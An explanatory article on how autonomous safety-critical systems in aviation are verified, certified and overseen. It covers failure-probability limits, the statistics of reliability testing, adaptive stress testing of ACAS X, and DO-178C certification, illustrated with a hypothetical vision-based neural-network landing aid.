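# Verification and human oversight of autonomous systems in aviation, dependable software and military operations

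## What it means to verify and oversee an autonomous system

An autonomous system chooses actions to reach a goal, within set limits and without a person directing each step. Aviation, industry and the armed forces use or are developing such systems. Many are safety-critical, meaning their failure can harm people, property or the environment. Before such a system enters service, someone has to establish that it is safe enough. Once it is in service, a person or a device has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

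No system is free of risk, so "safe enough" needs a definition. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between airline and military service. Airlines have set a demanding standard. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

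### Automation and autonomy

Automation carries out a fixed task by rules its designers set. For example, I-Connect007's *'Eyes' for the Autopilot* describes the instrument landing system at large airports, in which ground antennas send radio signals that the autopilot follows down to the runway. People have already chosen the runway and the path.

A system becomes autonomous when it makes such choices itself. In *Development of an Autoland System for General Aviation Aircraft*, Siegel and Hansman designed an emergency system that selects a landing site and guides a small aircraft there when its engine has failed or its pilot is disoriented or incapacitated.

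Autonomy is a matter of degree. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes a spectrum from present autopilots to an aircraft flying in civil airspace without a pilot. Military usage depends on how targets are chosen. US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

### An imagined landing aid

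Smaller airports often lack the ground equipment for automatic landing, but a camera on the aircraft could take its place. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that student pilots also use visual cues to land, learning to judge distance and approach path from the apparent size and shape of the runway.

A hypothetical aid of this kind on a large civil aircraft follows the design in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Its input is the picture from a camera in the aircraft's nose. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on many labelled examples, draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds the runway's four corners inside that box. Ordinary geometry then converts the corners into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.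 The autopilot steers by that output while a pilot watches.

The aid is meant to work only under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Cappi and colleagues define most of it with six numbers:

- The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the aiming point, a marked spot 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.
- Its path slopes down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the centreline.
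- It banks no more than 10 degrees, points within 10 degrees of the runway's heading, and holds its nose between level and 8 degrees down.

The runway must also carry standard markings and be fully visible, and the aircraft must not be in the approach cone of any other runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement for clear daylight with no fog or rain.

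*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a real counterpart to the imagined aid. The Swiss company Daedalean studied the system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and flew it on eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021. The paper's list of possible failures includes "Erroneous guidance while landing, not indicated", which is the worst failure for both the real system and the imagined one. If the aid stops working and a warning sounds, the pilot can climb away and try again, but if it reports a wrong position with full confidence, no warning sounds and the autopilot follows the error towards the ground.

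### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system, or a part of it, meets its written requirements. Dario and colleagues checked their training data this way, testing whether 12,212 synthetic runway images from the public LARD collection fell inside the six-number landing cone. Only 7,868 of them (about 64 percent) did, and the team discarded the rest before training their network. They could do this check without judging whether the cone was the right requirement.

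Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, meet the needs of real use. The original LARD specification itself had faults. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) report in *LARD 2.0* that sampling from its cone produced unrealistic landing scenarios. The collection also covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. A network could have met every requirement in the specification and still been of little use to most airlines. *LARD 2.0* redraws the cone, with separate limits on bank and heading for three stretches of the approach, and extends the specification to airports with several runways.

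The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes by far the largest class of software failures to errors in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements, and only a tiny proportion to errors in code. It also reports that reliable data on software failures are hard to find, so this ranking is based more on professional experience than on counts of failures.

Certification is an authority's formal decision to permit a system's use, based on evidence from the developer. To get a new airliner approved in the United States, for example, a manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate. Its evidence includes safety analyses under section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules, which governs aircraft equipment and systems. The FAA then decides whether the design complies.

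### How safe a large aircraft's systems must be

Section 25.1309 works through failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft and the people in or near it, and the worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on the rule, gives these limits for the three most serious grades:

| Failure condition | Effect | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
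|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA has harmonised these terms with European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance. "About" means that a calculated result may exceed the limit by a factor of two for a major condition and a factor of three for the other two conditions.

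The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 1 in 10 million for all system-caused catastrophes together. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and shared the ceiling equally among them:

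10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit therefore rests on round-number estimates. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record in service. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring at least once.

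A system must meet the numerical limit, and it must also have no single failure that could lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the developer can show that they are independent of one another. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit per flight, so a developer cannot lower the calculated risk by averaging it over hours of cruise. If it would be catastrophic for the imagined aid to give wrong guidance without a warning, this may happen on no more than about one landing in a billion.

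These probabilities suit hazards that occur at a measurable rate, such as a part wearing out, but mistakes in requirements or design have no such rate. Engineers once found these mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. For those, it relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous where failure would be worse. A wrong answer from a neural network fits neither category well, because no part has broken and no engineer has made an identifiable mistake.

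### Why autonomy strains this approach

A specification has to state the conditions that the system will encounter, but nobody can list them all for a system that perceives the open world. Cappi and colleagues name temperature, wind, visibility, sensor noise, runway slope and fixed obstacles, and note that the list could be infinite, depending on the level of detail. Designers make the problem tractable by narrowing the domain, as the six numbers do, but someone then has to ensure that the system operates only inside that domain. The limits also describe the aircraft, while the network receives only pixels, so an aircraft within all six limits can still produce an image full of glare.

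Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional aviation software back to a requirement, but a neural network learns to recognise a runway from training data, without an engineer writing the rule. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot write a full specification. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), traceability and formal analysis do not carry over directly to such a network, and in practice assurance often consists only of measuring its accuracy on data withheld from training. This measures average performance on the withheld images and gives much weaker grounds for trusting the network on an image unlike any of them. Dario and colleagues note that networks also fail on some images that closely resemble their training data.

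Finally, approval applies to a particular design, which may later change. The National Research Council's 2014 review describes adaptive systems, which learn during operation, so their response to the same inputs varies over time. A developer can avoid this by freezing the network before approval, as with the imagined landing aid. Even then, airports repaint their markings, cameras age, and the developer will eventually want to install a retrained version. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writes that such systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates, among other things.

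### Evidence before use and supervision during use

Assurance and oversight are the two safeguards against accidents caused by a faulty system. Assurance is the evidence that people gather before the system is used, from tests, adherence to standards, mathematical proof and structured safety arguments. Oversight takes place during use and may come from a person who watches and can intervene, or from a runtime monitor, a simpler, trusted device that overrides the complex system when a safety limit is near.

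A short calculation shows how each bears on the other. For the landing aid,

P(wrong guidance goes uncorrected) = P(network is wrong) × P(safeguard misses the error, given that the network is wrong).

Suppose the evidence gathered beforehand supports an error rate of one landing in 100,000 for the network. For the combined system to reach one in a billion, the pilot or monitor can miss only one in 10,000 of those errors. If the evidence supports only one in 10,000, the pilot or monitor can miss only one in 100,000. Supervision must therefore be more reliable when there is less evidence about the network, and a developer who doubts the supervision needs stronger evidence about the network.

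The second factor is a conditional probability, because the pilot's errors may not be independent of the network's. Low sun that confuses the network may also dazzle the pilot, and multiplying their separate error rates would then understate the risk. A monitor that uses other sensors avoids some of this problem. Dario and colleagues built one that assumes a satellite position fix and motion sensors, and rejects any image taken outside the landing cone. It could not check weather or light, because their data included neither, so it would accept an image blurred by fog but taken from a correct position. In that case, safety depends on the pilot or on prior evidence of how the network behaves in fog.

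Experts and regulators disagree about how much to count on the pilot. The National Research Council argued in 2007 that people on whom safety depends are part of the system, and that the evidence should include an estimate of the probability that they will act as required. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. It lets a developer assume a correct response if the crew will recognise the warning and can act on it in time without excessive workload. This is workable, but the calculation then has no figure for crew error. EASA holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts, and means of override and recovery.

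The landing aid's worst failure is a hard case under any of these views because it gives the crew no warning. The pilot can detect it only from the view ahead and the other instruments, and an airliner at 140 knots crosses the aid's entire three-mile domain in less than 80 seconds.

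## How much testing can prove

The most direct way to find a system's failure rate is to run it for a long time and count the failures. For a rate of one in a billion, this takes longer than any developer can wait, even if the system never fails during the test.

### The failure-free hours needed

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate r per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then

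P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−rt).

A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r needs a test that a worse system would pass at most 5 percent of the time. Setting exp(−rt) = 0.05 gives

t = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

For a rate of one in a billion, t is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to log that many. At a more typical 3,000 hours a year, it would need a million years, and a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

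The same rule applies to landings. To show by testing that the imagined landing aid gives wrong guidance without a warning on fewer than one landing in a billion, its developer needs about 3 billion landings without such an error. Daedalean's flight trial in Florida had eighteen approaches. Even if all of them were faultless, they would rule out only error rates above about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

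Having a pilot or monitor catch the network's errors reduces the testing the network needs, but the developer must also test this safeguard. If the safeguard misses one error in 10,000, the network is allowed one error in 100,000 landings, which takes about 300,000 faultless landings to show. A hundred aircraft making five landings a day each would finish in 20 months. Showing that the safeguard is that reliable takes about 30,000 network errors, all of them caught. At one error per 100,000 landings, those errors would take 3 billion landings to arise. The developer can avoid this only by provoking errors on purpose, and must then argue that they resemble the real ones.

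### Attempts to get round the limit

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined several ways of shortening the test. They worked at NASA, and their first step was to show why the formula applies to software at all. Software does not wear out, and a program is either right or wrong for a given input. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is

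1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt),

which is the same exponential law.

One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from bugs that programmers have already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, as Butler and Finelli assumed, reaching a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would take 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because programmers first find and remove the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time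 rose almost twelvefold.

Running tests faster than real time works for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and at that rate testing to the same target would take 1.14 million years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common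 than independence would predict. Testing also cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates required. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. The same problem applies to a landing aid with two neural networks, particularly if both learned from the same images.

### How much prior evidence must carry

So far the calculation has used only the test results. Engineers usually know more about a system, and they can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. An assessor assigns probabilities to different failure rates before the test (the prior), then updates them with the results.

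Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who starts with almost no knowledge. After t₀ failure-free hours, this person should give the following probability to a further t hours without failure:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

With t equal to t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. They then asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the assessor had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46 to 50 percent, so the test added very little.

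A difficulty with this method is that few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the rate p to be claimed. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. For n failure-free trials, that prior places probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest at the edge of the claimed limit, where an inadequate system is hardest to expose. The resulting confidence C in the claim is

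C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For small failure rates, the number of trials needed is therefore

n ≈ [ln(C ÷ (1 − C)) − ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ))] ÷ (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles a car must drive without a death to support the claim that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car meets its goal of being a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

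The formula gives these figures for the landing aid, again with a goal a hundred times stricter than the claim and a final confidence of 95 percent:

| Confidence before testing that the aid meets the goal | Faultless landings to claim 1 error in 100,000 | Faultless landings to claim 1 error in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 297,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 75,000 | 755 million |
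| 94% | 19,000 | 195 million |

Good prior evidence makes the test feasible for the weaker claim, but confidence in the stronger claim would come almost entirely from the prior. An assessor would have to be 94.95 percent confident before testing to be 95 percent confident after ten million faultless landings.

Such confidence is hard to justify. It could come from a good record with the same development method, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and someone must first have shown that all ten products met the target. Zhao and colleagues would instead draw confidence from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. For the landing aid,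 such a subsystem would be a monitor that does not depend on machine learning.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for the possibility that test results are not independent. They find that if an assessor's initial confidence is below a certain level, a run of good results eventually lowers their confidence that the system is reliable enough, which can make testing pointless. Correlation is a concern for a camera system because successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so counting each frame as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

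Engineers disagree about what follows from this. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit for software. They write that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They also object to using the difficulty of measurement to defend certification without numbers. Their case is persuasive because even a weakly supported figure shows how much of a safety claim still rests on judgement.

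### Simulation and rare events

Computers can simulate far more landings than aircraft can fly. A simulator for the landing aid would choose an airport, an approach path, weather and light, and then draw the camera's view. The network estimates the aircraft's position, the autopilot responds, and the simulator draws the next view from the new position. At the end, the program compares the aid's estimates with the exact positions in the simulation. If each landing takes 80 seconds, 3 billion landings amount to about 7,600 years of flight. Ten thousand computers running in real time would finish them in nine months.

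Developers can reduce the work through scenario-based testing, in which they simulate situations chosen for being representative, difficult or both, such as a wet runway facing a low sun. This is a good way to find faults, but the pass rate on hand-picked cases doesn't measure how often the system will fail in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer statistical rules on when to stop such testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

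Importance sampling keeps the link to real frequencies. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that severe glare affects one landing in 10,000 and that the network gives wrong guidance on one in 1,000 of those landings. Glare then causes one error in 10 million landings, and ordinary simulation would need about that many runs to produce a single case. The tester instead puts glare into half of 100,000 runs and sees about 50 errors. Because glare is 5,000 times as common in the test as in life, each error counts as only 1/5,000 of an error:

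(50 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 100,000 = 10⁻⁷.

The method has recovered the right answer with a hundredth of the runs, but it depends on knowing how common glare is. If glare actually occurs in one landing in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). ACAS X warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The FAA was developing it to replace TCAS, which had been in service since 1993.

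The test worked in these steps:

1. The team defined the failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.
2. They simulated two aircraft, each with a pilot and its own copy of ACAS X. Starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data and were likely to lead to a near collision.
3. At each time step, a number called a random seed determined what the pilots did next. The search algorithm chose the seed, and so controlled the pilots' manoeuvres without needing to see inside ACAS X.
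4. Each simulated encounter received a score. The program added up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the steps and, if the aircraft missed each other, subtracted a penalty that grew with the distance between them. The best score therefore went to the most probable path to a near collision.
5. The algorithm, a form of the tree search used in programs that play Go, tried 2,000 continuations before each choice. It concentrated on promising ones but kept returning to those it had seldom tried.

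The search found near collisions in 18 percent of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 percent of those with three aircraft. The encounters began in dangerous positions and the algorithm steered them towards failure, so these percentages are not accident rates. The search found many more near collisions than random simulation did in the same computing time.

Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but the pilot's second delay left too little time. In a three-aircraft case, all three received the same climb rate and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. This flaw arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew of it and were working on it.

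The team's simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. It also left out the early traffic alerts that make sudden manoeuvres less likely, so it exaggerated some dangers and hid others. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues more broadly that validation of collision-avoidance systems has relied heavily on fast simulation, with only limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots.

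Random simulation was still necessary to estimate overall risk. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 percent compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. One set contained 75 million encounters. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Stress testing helped to explain the remaining risk, but a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists, unlike the mathematical proofs that other researchers produced for simplified versions of ACAS X.

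The method also works on other flight software. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), it found more failures, and more probable ones, than random simulation or a form of importance sampling. To test the landing aid, the algorithm could vary sun angle, cloud shadow, gusts and runway wear until the position error exceeded a limit without triggering a warning. The ACAS X team could take the probabilities of pilots' manoeuvres from radar records, but the aid's developer would need comparable data on glare and worn paint.

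### The gap between simulation and flight

Once computing is cheap, the main limit on what testing can prove is how far the simulator can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 about test equipment and the means of judging whether an answer is correct. Judging the answer is easy in a simulated landing because the true position is known. The rendered images are the weaker part, since a neural network may respond to details that a camera would never record, or miss effects that the renderer leaves out.

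Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh an enormous number of runs. Suppose the simulated landings support an error rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits something that raises the true rate to one in 100,000. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is a hundred times the target. More runs in the same simulator would not reduce it.

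Recent work has not closed this gap. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that testing and simulation are widely used but provide no formal guarantees. According to the report, their problems include poor measures of coverage and doubtful relevance to real deployment. It gives visual input to aircraft autopilots as an example that needs new forms of certification.

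Engineers can check a simulator against flight data. The landing aid could run in the background on ordinary flights, without steering, while a recorder compares its output with the aircraft's position from other instruments. The log would have to separate errors that trigger a warning from those that do not. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

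### When the system or its surroundings change

Background flights would be easiest to arrange at large airports, which have radio landing systems to compare against, but the aid is meant for smaller ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study how much evidence from one setting can support claims about another. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous and wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 scenarios. With 200 faultless summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 faultless winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. More winter scenarios add almost nothing, because they don't remove the doubt about whether the seasons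 are comparable.

A software update raises the same doubt about the system itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be. A conventional update may change only one module, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on every image, including those it used to handle correctly.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much new testing a changed version needs. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the earlier test results still count. The assessor has to make up for any doubt with new testing. If 75,000 faultless landings and a 90 percent prior supported the claim of one error in 100,000 for the landing aid's first version, then by their formula an assessor who is 99 percent confident that the retrained version is no worse needs about 21,000 new landings.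 One who is 80 percent confident needs about 190,000, more than twice as many as the first version needed. The original 90 percent prior applied to the old network, and the assessor cannot just transfer it to the new one.

Stress testing can look for ways an update has made a system worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two simulators from the same random seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and rewarded the search when only the system under test failed. They used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. A developer could compare a retrained runway network with its predecessor in the same way, and would have grounds to reject the update if the search found plausible landings that only the new version got wrong.

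## How aircraft software is certified today

No practical test can show that software fails only once in a billion hours, so authorities approve aircraft software largely on evidence of how people specified, wrote and checked it. Three industry standards explain how to produce that evidence. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers safety assessment, the search for hazards and their causes. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers how to develop the aircraft and its systems, including how to validate their requirements. For software, it refers developers to RTCA's DO-178C.

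DO-178C dates from December 2011 and makes only modest changes to the 1992 edition, DO-178B, so most findings about the older edition still apply. Using DO-178C is voluntary. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European guidance on airborne software, a developer may propose another method that ensures equivalent software safety. A developer who chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the software's level, but may propose different activities for doing so.

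### From hazard to assurance level

Besides its neural network, the hypothetical landing aid contains ordinary software that decides when to stop steering and warn the crew. The existing certification process suits this software well.

Safety engineers start with the whole aircraft, listing its functions and working out what would happen if each one failed. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that a function can be lost, work wrongly or act when it should not, and that loss is often the least serious of these. For the warning function, loss is the worst, because an unnecessary warning only leads to a second approach. Engineers may then change the design, for example by adding a backup, which they must also examine for hazards.

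The software's assurance level depends on the worst failure condition that it could cause or contribute to. A missing warning could contribute to a catastrophe, so the warning software is level A. The number of objectives, as listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, rises with the severity of that condition:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
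| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

At level D, the developer mainly has to show that the software's requirements agree with the system's and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds checks on the detailed design and the source code. The two objectives that apply only at level A are a demanding measure of test coverage and a check on any machine code the compiler added that has no counterpart in the source code.

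### From requirement to code to test

System engineers give the software team a requirement: the aid must stop steering and warn the crew if it loses the runway while steering, or if its camera fails. The team turns this into high-level requirements, which might add that the warning must start within half a second. Low-level requirements then supply enough detail to write code from. One might state that the runway counts as lost after five successive images without a detection. A programmer can now write the decision as

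warn if (A and B) or C,

where A means that the aid is steering, B that it has lost the runway and C that the camera has failed.

The developer records links, called traces, from each requirement to the more detailed ones below it, then to the code, and also to the tests and their results. A reviewer can use these traces to find the requirement that justifies any line of code, or the test that checks any requirement. Code without a corresponding requirement may do something nobody intended, and a requirement without a test is unverified.

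The developer must satisfy some objectives "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that this means someone other than the author of an item must verify it. The programmer who forgot a case while writing the warning code could easily forget it again while reviewing the code. Higher levels require independence for more objectives.

### Testing each condition in a decision

The coverage measure for level A is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tester must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The warning decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

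| Test | A: aid is steering | B: runway lost | C: camera failed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Warn |
| 2 | False | True | False | Do not warn |
| 3 | True | False | False | Do not warn |
| 4 | True | False | True | Warn |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C.

Level B requires only that the whole decision comes out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. If a programmer left out B and wrote "A or C", the code would still pass both tests. Test 3 would expose the mistake, because the warning would sound with the runway in plain view. As the number of conditions grows, MC/DC quickly comes to need far fewer tests than trying every combination. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need only 11 tests.

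Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss an error. Suppose the programmer wrote the decision so that it warns if either "A and B" or C is true, but not if both are. This version passes all four tests. It fails only when all three conditions are true, which happens when the camera breaks during an approach and the aid loses the runway as a result.

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code the tests cover. Rushby finds three purposes in this rule: it makes testing thorough, forces the team to write requirements about as detailed as the code, and reveals code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so a developer who proposes a substitute for MC/DC might achieve one and miss the other two. Many developers would like a substitute. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision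 Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Review by the authority

The certification authority takes part from the beginning. It agrees with the manufacturer on which rules apply to the aircraft, and the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance. The software developer writes a plan explaining how it will satisfy the objectives. Reviewers then examine the work at set stages, while they can still ask for changes. EASA expects the developer to submit certain records and supply any others on request.

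The authority approves the software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from systems affecting one another in unexpected ways. Rushby cites an incident in which the slats, movable surfaces that add lift, retracted during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. An inspection of either system alone could easily have missed this interaction.

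### Where the runway network does not fit

The warning software can go through this process without difficulty because people can write down what it should do in every case. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) of NASA reconstructed the unstated argument behind DO-178C, in work for the FAA. They found that the argument relies on a separate safety process to supply requirements that include everything needed for safety. If those requirements are adequate, software that implements them correctly is safe, so DO-178C has to establish only that the software is correct.

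Engineers can write a high-level requirement for the runway network, such as a maximum error in the position of the runway's corners, but they cannot write the low-level requirements. Training instead produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and engineers cannot trace any one weight's value to a requirement. One DO-178C objective is that data a program loads must be correct and complete. Reviewers can check a table of runway lengths against a survey, but they have no known correct value to check a weight against.

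Coverage measures are also much less informative for neural networks. A developer can trace, review and test the program that runs the network like any other code, but the program mostly multiplies and adds. Its few decisions are simple, such as whether a sum is above zero, and a single image can produce both outcomes thousands of times. A handful of images might therefore achieve full MC/DC while providing almost no evidence about whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk.

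The rules for changes are also hard to apply after retraining. Before modifying approved software, a developer following EASA's guidance analyses what the change affects and decides what to verify again. If someone changes the five-image limit in the warning function, the traces show which tests to repeat. But retraining may change every weight, so the developer cannot use the traces to narrow down the tests.

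SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need. Standards bodies have since been drafting one.

### Does a rigorous process show that the product is safe?

Engineers disagree about how much the certification process proves, even for conventional software. The best evidence in its favour is the safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no loss of an aircraft in passenger service that investigators had ascribed to software failure. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warning systems, which depend on software, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes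 had caused half of all aviation deaths.

Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Those crashes count against the record only if "software failure" includes software that correctly carries out an unsafe requirement. Daniels had already found that software did this in most of the incidents he examined, including one in which an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Rushby goes further and attributes essentially all failures of flight software to faulty requirements and none to programming errors. The process therefore seems good at turning requirements into correct code, which is what DO-178 covers, but weaker at getting the requirements right.

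Even a perfect record could not confirm the numerical target. According to Rushby's *Explaining Certification*, the A320 family has flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. That record can support a failure rate no lower than about one per 100 million hours, ten times the limit. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other knowledge should give the fleet only a 9 percent chance of flying another billion hours without such a failure.

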